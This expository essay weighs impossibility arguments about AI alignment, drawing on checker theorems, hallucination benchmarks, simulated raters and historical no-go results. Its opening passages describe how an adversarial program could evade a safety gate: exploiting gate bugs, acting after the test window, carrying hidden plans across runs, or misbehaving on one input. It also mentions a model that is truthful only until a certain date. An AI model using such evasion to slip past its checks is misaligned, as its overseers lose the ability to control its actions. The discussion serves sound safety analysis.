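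The danger depends on which errors the gate makes. If the gate sometimes accepts bad programs, an adversary can search for one. If the gate is sound, the contrary construction can only produce good programs that the gate rejects, which only wastes effort. The adversary then has to find a mistake in the gate's code, a harm that the specification leaves out, or a way to act after the tested period. A developer can block the last by stopping all programs in use at the step where the test stopped and preventing them from carrying hidden plans over to their next run.

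Checkers that rely on testing are more vulnerable. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that changes over time and is tested at each stage on a finite set of inputs. At every stage it behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so it passes every test without ever being safe. An adversary can build such a system from the list of test inputs, without the checker's code. If the developer instead picks an input at random after the system is fixed, from a range a million times larger than the old test set, the system will almost certainly fail that single test.

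A better adversary would misbehave on just one input, as in another of Gumbau Mezquita's constructions. Random tests would almost never find the fault, and its rarity would give no protection if the adversary could cause that input to occur. A defence has to work without finding the input first. The rule that the email assistant can send attachments only to listed addresses works this way.

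## Turning an impossibility claim into an experiment

No experiment can refute a correct proof. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about proofs that every language model must sometimes give false answers. Those proofs rely on functions that no computer can compute, so no simulation can rebut them. But an experiment can show whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system and whether the predicted effect is large enough to matter.

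### From a theorem to a prediction

Take again a program that checks whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one. It reads the text once, from left to right, and according to its documentation it has 4 bits of memory. We can test whether the bounded-state argument applies to it as follows:

1. Name a quantity that someone can measure. Here it is the smallest number of opening brackets in a text that the program misjudges.
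2. Derive a number or a curve from the theorem. With only 16 states, the program must misjudge some text with at most 16 opening brackets.
3. Work out what a rival account predicts. If the program also keeps a tally in a file, it can handle far longer texts.
4. Decide beforehand which result would count against the claim. There are 289 texts that consist of up to 16 opening brackets followed by up to 16 closing ones. Correct verdicts on all of them would count against it.
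5. Vary the premise. If we block access to the file, the mistakes should appear. If we then add one bit of memory, the limit should move from 16 to 32.

If the program passes all 289 texts, the theorem is still true. The program must have more than 4 bits of memory, so the theorem's limit for 4-bit programs doesn't apply to it. Step 4 matters because people can explain away almost any result once they have seen it.

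### Pérez-Acle's simulations

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes run a program for nearly its whole time limit. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary programs require this, so Pérez-Acle measured the frequency in random programs. The experiment used 200,000 programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. The programs ran on a simulated machine with a few simple instructions, such as copying a number, jumping to another line, publishing a number and performing one forbidden operation.

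The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the forbidden operation had not occurred. Pérez-Acle needed the true answers to find out which verdicts were wrong. A program counted as safe only if it stopped without a violation, provably entered a harmless loop or contained no forbidden instruction. The error counts excluded programs that none of these checks could settle.

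Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. At every length, half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation by step 6. The latest did so at step 123.

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | From 0% of the shortest programs to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 steps | Up to 2.9%, depending on program length |
| 32 steps | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | Two programs |
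| 128 steps or more | None |

There were about 35,000 unsafe programs, so the last row suggests that a 128-step test misses fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe programs of this kind. But the programs left out could include one that acts extremely late. The first row also shows that a test long enough for short programs may be too short for longer ones.

Pérez-Acle then changed the premise by replacing random programs with hostile ones. Each hostile program ran a gatekeeper on its own code and did the opposite of the verdict. The experiment used eight gatekeepers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that rejected everything.

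One kind of error did not shrink as the test got longer. The confidentiality rule requires a program that receives a secret bit to publish the same sequence of numbers whichever value the bit has. Suppose a program publishes sevens forever, one every two steps if the bit is 0 and one every three steps if it is 1. The full sequences are identical, so the program obeys the rule. But after 60 steps, it has published 30 sevens in one run and 20 in the other, and the test wrongly rejects it because the records differ.

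The test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs for this reason with 1,024 steps and 5,434 with 4,096 steps. In tests of 64 steps or more, this error affected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Comparing only the part that both runs have published would remove the error, but it would also pass a program that publishes a number for one value of the bit and nothing for the other.

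A control experiment showed what a bounded test can and cannot detect. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed every test up to a million steps, and by then had checked every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program was written to act when it found a square of one million or more, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

The theory also predicts that any certifier that never passes an unsafe program will miss some safe program that is longer than the certifier by a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle checked this with four certifiers that had 64 to 409 characters of code. For each one, the simulation built a safe program that was 938 to 949 characters longer than the certifier that missed it.

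Cautious gatekeepers can also reject a larger share of safe systems as the number of states grows. One simple gatekeeper admits a system only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It never admitted an unsafe system, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and warns that the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave. Agents' programs aren't random, but they aren't necessarily hostile either. To find out where they fall between these extremes, an experimenter could test the gatekeeper on programs that agents write for real tasks, then repeat the test with agents that have a reason to evade it, both with and without access to the gatekeeper's code.

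### Hallucination as a natural test

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Hallucination is the subject of an impossibility theorem, rival explanations and published measurements, so we can compare them.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that answers every question, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each. The model hallucinates if its answer differs from f's on at least one possible question. They use the diagonal method to construct an f that differs from every model on a list at least once, then refine the construction so that every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many questions.

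Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in real models. But they choose f to contradict the models, so the theorem doesn't show that models must be wrong about capital cities or tax law. It also doesn't predict an error rate. A model could answer all 6,000 questions in a benchmark correctly and still be wrong on infinitely many others.

The paper does make some quantitative predictions. For example, a model can't list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large enough. If the model can write at most a million tokens and each string takes at least one, it must fail at n = 20, because there are 1,048,576 such strings. This limit is real, but few users will ever reach it.

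One reply to the theorem is that a model doesn't have to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's post of the same title about the paper says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error unless f returns those words. They also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside knowledge about f, for example from a database.

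Suzuki and colleagues give another reply. They prove that with enough correct training data, a suitable method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. Suppose users send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. A model that fails on every prompt after prompt 20 fails on infinitely many prompts, but users see a failure only about once in a million prompts.

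This shows that inevitable failures need not be frequent, but the method in the proof is useless in practice. It memorises the training examples and returns an empty answer to anything else. Suppose 99.6% of prompts have at most 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space. The paper's formula then requires about 10<sup>34</sup> examples to guarantee a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be huge, and explain that they deliberately assumed nothing about the structure of language.

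### What the measured rates show

The company Artificial Analysis tests how often models answer when they should have abstained. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The models had no search engine or other tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partly correct answers}+\text{abstentions}}.$$

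The questions that a model answers correctly do not count, so this is not the share of its answers that are false.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised version of the test, gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher rate, which can be calculated from its other results. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions, or about 69% of those it did not answer correctly.

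The table compares some of these results with others from 2025. Some of its figures follow from the published ones by the same arithmetic.

| Model | Year | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

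Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to the same share of questions, but their hallucination rates differ widely because there were many more questions Haiku could not answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the questions between the two years, removing those that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting others.

The theorem applies equally to all these models, so it can't explain why one has a rate of 4% and another 69%, or why the rate changes between versions of a model. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for one OpenAI model to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest increase in accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving fewer wrong answers rather than more correct ones.

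These figures are compatible with the explanation that models guess because guessing improves their scores, but they don't confirm it, because the models differ in many ways. A better test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), which is 0% for k = 0, 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. If the explanation of Kalai and colleagues is right, the hallucination rate should fall as k rises, so an unchanged rate would count against it.

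The experimenter should also record how many questions each copy answers correctly, since a model can avoid all hallucinations by declining to answer every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have come fourth out of 36 in the original ranking by net score.

Abstaining also helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a 2026 paper, notes that models can repeat common human misconceptions as well as guess at random. If a model gives the same false answer every time, asking it repeatedly and comparing the answers won't expose the error. The paper adds that graders can mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from their list, so some answers counted as hallucinations may be correct.

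### An experiment with simulated raters

Cao argues that more labels can't lower the failure rate below a floor set by the capacity of human feedback. The main rival account is that people can answer further questions about the same wishes, so the information accumulates. We can build a simulation in which both accounts give exact predictions.

Suppose every simulated law firm has ten yes-or-no policies for its email assistant, such as whether it may use clients' first names. A random number generator sets each firm's policies, so there are M = 1,024 equally likely profiles. The rater is a program that knows the profile and answers questions about one policy at a time. It is wrong 10% of the time, so each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information. The assistant succeeds only if it gets all ten policies right.

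In one version, every case has a new profile that is unrelated to earlier ones. The assistant has one answer about the current profile, and all its other answers concern earlier cases. As log₂ 1,024 is 10, Cao's floor is

$$1-\frac{0.53+1}{10}\approx 0.85,$$

however many answers the assistant has collected. In the other version the profile never changes, so after m answers the floor is 1 − (0.53m + 1)/10, or zero if that is negative.

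The floor is only a lower bound on the failure rate, so we also need the rate that a good assistant should reach. If the profile is fixed, the assistant can ask about each policy equally often and take the majority answer. After 30 answers, for example, it has three per policy. Each majority is right 97.2% of the time, and all ten are right with probability 0.972<sup>10</sup>, or about 75%.

| Answers collected | New profile each time: floor | New profile each time: expected failures | Same profile: floor | Same profile: expected failures |
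|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99.8% | 85% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 85% | 99.8% | 37% | 65% |
| 30 | 85% | 99.8% | 0% | 25% |
| 50 | 85% | 99.8% | 0% | 8% |
| 70 | 85% | 99.8% | 0% | 3% |

With 1,000 simulated firms in each row, chance would rarely move a measured rate by more than about 3 percentage points, so the two accounts are easy to tell apart. A rate clearly below the floor would mean that the program has a mistake, such as a prompt that reveals the profile, and would not refute Fano's inequality.

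The experimenter can then vary how much of the profile persists. Suppose the assistant has learned the permanent policies from many earlier cases and receives one answer about each new case. It should fail 94% of the time if five of the ten policies change from case to case, 55% if two change, and 10% if only one changes. A rate below 85% therefore shows that earlier answers carry information about the current case, which Cao's premise rules out.

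Rater accuracy should also matter. With a fixed profile and ten answers, the expected failure rate is 0% if the rater is never wrong, 65% if it is wrong 10% of the time and 97% if it is wrong 30% of the time. A rater that is wrong half the time gives no information, so the failure rate stays at 99.9% however many answers it gives.

In the simulation, the experimenter chooses how persistent the wishes are, so it can't show how persistent people's wishes are. Testing that requires a real assistant and real lawyers. The assistant drafts replies to a series of cases and receives corrections on earlier drafts but not on the current one. If wishes are unrelated from case to case, its error rate should stay flat. A falling error rate would count against Cao's premise, unless the assistant is just getting better at writing replies. To check this, a second copy should receive the same number of corrections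 from a different firm. The gap between the two error rates then measures what the assistant has learned about this firm.

Because nobody knows M or the raters' capacity in this second experiment, it can test whether earlier feedback helps, but not whether the failure rate is close to a particular floor.

### Whether Young's ratio is a useful measure

Young says the safety-capability ratio, I(O;S)/H(O), makes claims about harm testable, where O is whether a case is harmful and S is the specification. Young suggests estimating H(O) from disagreement among people who label cases, and I(O;S) from how well the system's predictions match observed harm. In Young's example, 1,000 triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, so the gap of 0.4 bits "falsifies perfect alignment".

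Such a result could show that one system is imperfect, but it couldn't support the claim that every possible specification must be imperfect, since another system might capture 0.7 bits. Young also states the testable prediction as I(O;S) ≤ H(O), which is true of any two quantities, so no correct measurement could contradict it.

Disagreement is also the wrong way to measure H(O). If doctors agree about every scenario and judge half of them harmful, H(O) is still 1 bit. Now suppose that in half of the scenarios 90% of doctors see harm, and in the other half 10% do. If we pick a scenario and a doctor at random, the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. Even a system that gives the exact share of doctors who see harm in each scenario captures only 0.53 bits, because it can't predict which doctor we will pick. Its ratio is 0.53, although no system that is given only the scenarios can do better. A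 fairer measure would divide by 0.53 instead of 1.

The proposed estimate of I(O;S) can also be too low. Suppose harmful and harmless cases are equally common, and a system always favours the right verdict but assigns it only 60% probability. The standard calculation subtracts the system's average prediction error in bits (its cross-entropy) from H(O), which gives 0.26 bits. But the favoured verdict is always right, so it provides the full 1 bit.

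The ratio might still be useful for comparing versions of one system on a fixed set of cases. But it doesn't distinguish minor harms from fatal ones, so a safety test should count the harmful cases the system permits at each level of severity and the harmless cases it refuses.

### Signs that a claim is untestable

The clearest sign is that someone changes a definition after each counterexample. Young describes this happening with harm. If a robot follows all its rules and still causes psychological harm, a defender of the rules can reply that psychological harm was never on the list. If critics find a harmful case that a definition permits, the definition's defenders can dismiss the case as "not truly harmful". Defenders of an impossibility argument can do the same by adding new kinds of harm whenever a system passes a test. Both sides can prevent this by agreeing before the test on the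 cases, their labels, and a rule for unforeseen cases.

Other definitions exclude counterexamples. For instance, no text a model produces could count as evidence under Buono's notion of originating a theorem. The person making the claim should be able to describe one possible observation that would change their mind.

A claim may also contain a number that nobody has measured. Suppose an assistant fails in 40% of cases with 1,024 possible profiles. Someone could make Cao's floor match by setting the capacity to 5 bits, since 1 − (5 + 1)/10 is 0.40. If the failure rate later drops to 20%, a capacity of 7 bits would match that too. The formula makes a prediction only if the capacity comes from a separate measurement.

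A claim that a model will fail "eventually", on "some input" or in "infinitely many" cases is untestable without a time limit or frequency. The model can pass any finite test and still fail eventually, so its success never counts against the claim. A testable version would include a number, such as at least one failure in 10,000 ordinary uses.

Finally, two hypotheses may predict the same observations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable under a given evaluation method only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of data. By this definition, a test that only records a model's answers today can't distinguish Arvan's two rules, "always tell the truth" and "tell the truth only until a certain date". But verifiability depends on the method, and experimenters can change it. They could set the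 model's clock forward, give it documents with later dates or examine whether its internal calculations use the date. Other tests like these might settle a claim that the first one can't, so anyone who calls the claim untestable in principle has to rule them out too.

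## Deciding how much weight an argument deserves

People often have to respond to an impossibility argument before anyone has run the relevant experiments. They then need a rough probability that the argument succeeds, meaning it shows that no method can provide the safety people need.

### From checks to a probability

An argument succeeds only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the derivation valid, so that the theorem follows from its assumptions?
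2. Do the premises match the real system, at least closely enough for the theorem to apply?
3. Does the conclusion matter, in that people need the thing it rules out in order to be safe?

A reader can give each answer a probability, assuming a yes to the questions before it, and multiply. With 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the result is

$$0.9\times 0.2\times 0.3 = 0.054,$$

or about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a completed premise list provides reasons for choosing them. A value of 0.9 might suit a short proof that several people have read. A value of 0.2 might suit a premise that available evidence counts against, such as Cao's premise that people's wishes in one case are unrelated to their wishes in the next. A value of 0.3 might suit a theorem that rules out only perfect reliability, since failures can be inevitable and still rare, as with hallucinations.

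Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely, so it helps to try a range. Pessimistic values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.8%, and generous values of 0.99, 0.4 and 0.5 give 20%. A reader who would do the same thing at both ends of the range doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, the reader can use the product to choose which check to work on. Verifying the proof by computer could raise 0.9 to almost 1, but the total would rise only from 5.4% to 6%. An experiment that raised the second number from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the total to about 22%.

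A result of 5% does not mean that alignment is 95% likely to be possible. If the argument fails, the reader is left with whatever view they would have held without it, known as the prior. An engineer who finds a mistake in a proof that a bridge will collapse hasn't shown that the bridge is safe. If the prior probability that alignment is impossible is p, the new probability is

$$0.054 + 0.946\,p.$$

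| Prior probability that alignment is impossible | After an argument with 5.4% support |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 52.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% |

The argument matters most to people who had thought impossibility very unlikely. The prior has to come from other evidence, such as how well existing methods work and whether their failures are becoming rarer. If someone's 10% already takes the argument into account, using the formula counts it twice.

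### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a similar formula for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Let f be the chance that the report's argument is flawed, r the risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and s the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is then

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s.$$

The risk estimate in a report can cover only the case where the report's argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

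The same reasoning applies when a report calls a catastrophe completely impossible, so a proof that an AI system is safe doesn't reduce the risk to zero. Likewise, doubt about a proof that alignment is impossible means the probability of impossibility is below 100%. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry.

One way to estimate how often arguments are flawed is to look at retractions of scientific papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that is a lower bound, since many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

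Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the machine would not produce a dangerous form of matter. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the reported risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 26%. For the papers on alignment, a 90% chance of being correct is a reasonable estimate for many of the main theorems but a generous one for the boldest conclusions, which often depend on an extra step that doesn't follow.

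Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in calculation from inadequate models and theories. The premises don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for many calculations, but not for the orbits of electrons. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. He left out an input, as does someone who treats a trained model as a closed system.

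Impossibility proofs have failed in this way too. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no deeper theory with hidden variables could explain the randomness of quantum mechanics. He assumed, without good reason, that these variables obey a rule about averages. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts how the physicist John Bell explained in the 1960s why the existing proofs showed far less than was claimed for them. Bell also proved a theorem of his own, which rules out only hidden-variable theories that meet a condition called locality.

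### Several arguments with one premise

Ten papers that argue for the same conclusion may provide little more evidence than one, because, as Ord and colleagues note, a second argument reduces the chance of being wrong only if it is independent of the first. The table shows the chance that at least one argument succeeds when each argument has the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Number of arguments | Fully independent | Same premise about real systems | Same premise and same conclusion |
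|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 12% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 43% | 19% | 6.0% |

If all the arguments depend on one premise with a probability of 20%, their combined support cannot exceed 20%, however many there are. If they also reach the same conclusion, which has a 30% chance of mattering, the limit falls to 6%. Adding nine more papers would only raise the probability that at least one derivation is valid.

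Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues all derive results from the halting problem. When their conclusions about AI all go from "no procedure judges every program" to a limit on the systems people will build, a reader should count that step once. An overview that cites these papers adds no further support. Cao's argument about feedback can be counted separately because it could succeed even if every program were easy to check.

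Several arguments can share a premise without being weaker for it, provided the premise is true. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) collected over a hundred results about networks of computers and found that they all rest on one idea, that a computer with the same information in two situations must behave the same way in both. That idea is secure, so the proofs don't need independent support for it.

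A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider shows what independent support looks like, because each backup argument covers a case in which the one before it is wrong. The analysis argued first that any tiny black holes the collider produced would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes of this kind would also have formed when cosmic rays hit the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If that reasoning failed too, the survival of very dense stars would show that such black holes couldn't consume the Earth quickly.

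### Secrecy with a short key

A valid theorem can have little effect on what people can achieve. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes a no-go theorem as a proof that certain assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be rejected. Engineers facing such a theorem can look for a requirement they are willing to give up.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, applied it to codes in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted text learns nothing about the message, so that the mutual information between the text and the message is zero. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Every message must still be possible given the intercepted text, so each message needs a key that turns it into that text.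 These keys must all be different, because the recipient couldn't decode the text if the same key produced it from two messages.

If there are four possible messages and only two keys, for example, an eavesdropper who intercepts the ciphertext can rule out at least two of the messages. For files in general, the key has to be as long as the file, so sending a gigabyte with perfect secrecy takes a gigabyte of random key, which the sender and recipient must share in advance and never reuse.

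The theorem ruled out perfect secrecy with a short, reusable key. It also drew attention to a requirement that people could relax, secrecy against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* proposed that two people could agree on a key over a public channel if an eavesdropper would find it "computationally infeasible" to work out the key from their messages. Modern ciphers rely on the same kind of difficulty. A 256-bit key can protect a gigabyte of data, despite being far shorter than the data, because trying all 2<sup>256</sup> keys at 10<sup>18</sup> a second would take about 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years.

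This protection is weaker than Shannon's. The number of keys determines only how long an exhaustive search would take, and codebreakers have broken many ciphers with faster methods. Attackers can also steal keys, which even perfect secrecy doesn't prevent. People accepted these risks because sharing a gigabyte of key for every gigabyte of data was impractical.

### Detecting computer viruses

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) used a diagonal argument to show that no program can identify every virus without error. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.

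The theorem refuted any promise of a perfect, general detector. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch many viruses, for instance by watching for operations that ordinary programs rarely perform. Commercial antivirus software also makes both kinds of mistake. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, draws the same practical conclusion and warns against overstating the theorem, because real computers have finite memory.

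But viruses were still causing harm almost twenty years after Cohen's paper, as Lemos (2003) reported in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*. Most of this harm didn't require anything like the contradictory virus. In one of Cohen's examples, a detector looks for a virus whose first line is 1234567, and an attacker evades it by changing the line to 123456. This would work just as well if perfect detection were possible in principle but too slow to use. So showing that a theorem about undecidability doesn't apply to a real computer doesn't show that the computer is safe.

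Cohen also pointed out that limiting sharing between programs and users avoids the detection problem. A computer that accepts no outside programs or data can't catch a virus from them, but it is much less useful. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide which files and tools an agent may use.

### Agreement between computers

Suppose three computers handle a bank transfer and must agree whether to complete or cancel it. One of them goes silent. It may have crashed, or its messages may just be slow. The other two may wait forever for it, but if they decide without it, it may already have decided differently.

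Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one computer may crash. They assumed that messages can take any length of time and that the computers have no shared clocks, time limits or way to detect a crash. Every procedure that could survive one crash has a starting state from which either of two decisions is still possible. From any such undecided state, the messages can arrive in an order that leads to another one. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which every message arrives but no computer ever decides.

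The result had immediate practical importance. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that systems researchers were designing procedures for this problem and arguing informally that they worked, when the theorem seemed to imply that they could not. Researchers then relaxed different parts of the problem:

- Timing: the computers assume that messages will eventually arrive within some time limit, or they use a detector that guesses which computers have crashed.
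- Certainty: the computers toss coins, and the chance of remaining undecided forever is zero. If each round has an even chance of ending in agreement, fewer than one run in a million is still undecided after 20 rounds.
- Exactness: the computers agree only approximately, for example on the time of day, by repeatedly averaging their values and discarding extreme ones.

Many widely used designs never let two computers decide differently, but they can still stall while the network is unreliable. A bank may prefer a delayed transfer to one that appears in only one of its databases. According to the prize citation that Lynch quotes, the theorem made designers clarify the conditions under which their systems work. AI developers could also benefit from stating which inputs, time limits and error rates a safety claim covers.

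### Limits that held

These theorems are famous partly because people found useful ways around them, so we can't use them to estimate how often impossibility theorems have useful workarounds. Experts also can't reliably guess whether a task is possible. In her 1989 survey, Lynch estimated that her own guesses had been wrong about half the time. In one case, she and her colleagues thought it very unlikely that n programs could take turns fairly by using a shared memory with fewer than n possible values. While trying to prove it impossible, they found a method that needed only about n/2 values.

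Some limits have never been overcome, such as the one that rules out perpetual motion machines, which would do useful work forever without a source of energy. The Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining proposals for such machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since. Relaxing an assumption doesn't help here, because it gives up what the inventor wanted. For example, a solar-powered clock can run for years, but it gets its energy from light.

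The laws of thermodynamics also gave engineers a limit to work toward. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T<sub>h</sub> and releases it at T<sub>c</sub>, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> of that heat into work. With steam at 800 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the limit is 62.5%. Engineers can therefore try to raise the steam temperature instead of searching for a perfect engine.

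The argument against perpetual motion does well on all three questions. The derivation is short, the premises have held up in measurements on every kind of machine, and the conclusion rules out exactly what the inventor promises. A physicist can therefore reject a complicated design without finding the mistake in it. A reader can likewise reject a checker advertised as never wrong about any program and always much faster than running it, because Pérez-Acle's bound excludes that combination. Someone who proposes to make a particular AI system safe enough for a particular job promises much less, and no law with a comparable record of tests rules that out.

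### Weak arguments and high stakes

Someone might accept that an argument has only 5% support and still want to act on it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. He therefore argues that dismissing such a risk requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

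A weak argument can also greatly change a very low estimate. Ord and colleagues consider that their own reasoning may be wrong. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

One objection is that this would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that experts have to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities they give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They argue that we know of no way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. People can describe plausible ways for AI to cause a disaster, so the risks may not cancel out in that case.

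These are good reasons to investigate a weak argument, but high stakes don't make its premises more likely. The probability of a disaster from this cause is also lower than 5%, because the impossibility would lead to one only if people built a powerful system anyway and its imperfections were fatal. If the chance of both were 10%, the impossibility would add about half a percentage point of risk. That is still tens of thousands of times Price's limit, which is enough to justify funding a check of the premises. A permanent halt would cost far more, and anyone proposing one has to consider the benefits people would lose and the chance that less careful developers would carry on.

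Whether the argument should change a decision also depends on the prior. If someone starts with a 10% probability that alignment is impossible, the argument raises it to about 15%. That should change their decision only if the probability at which they would stop development lies between 10% and 15%.
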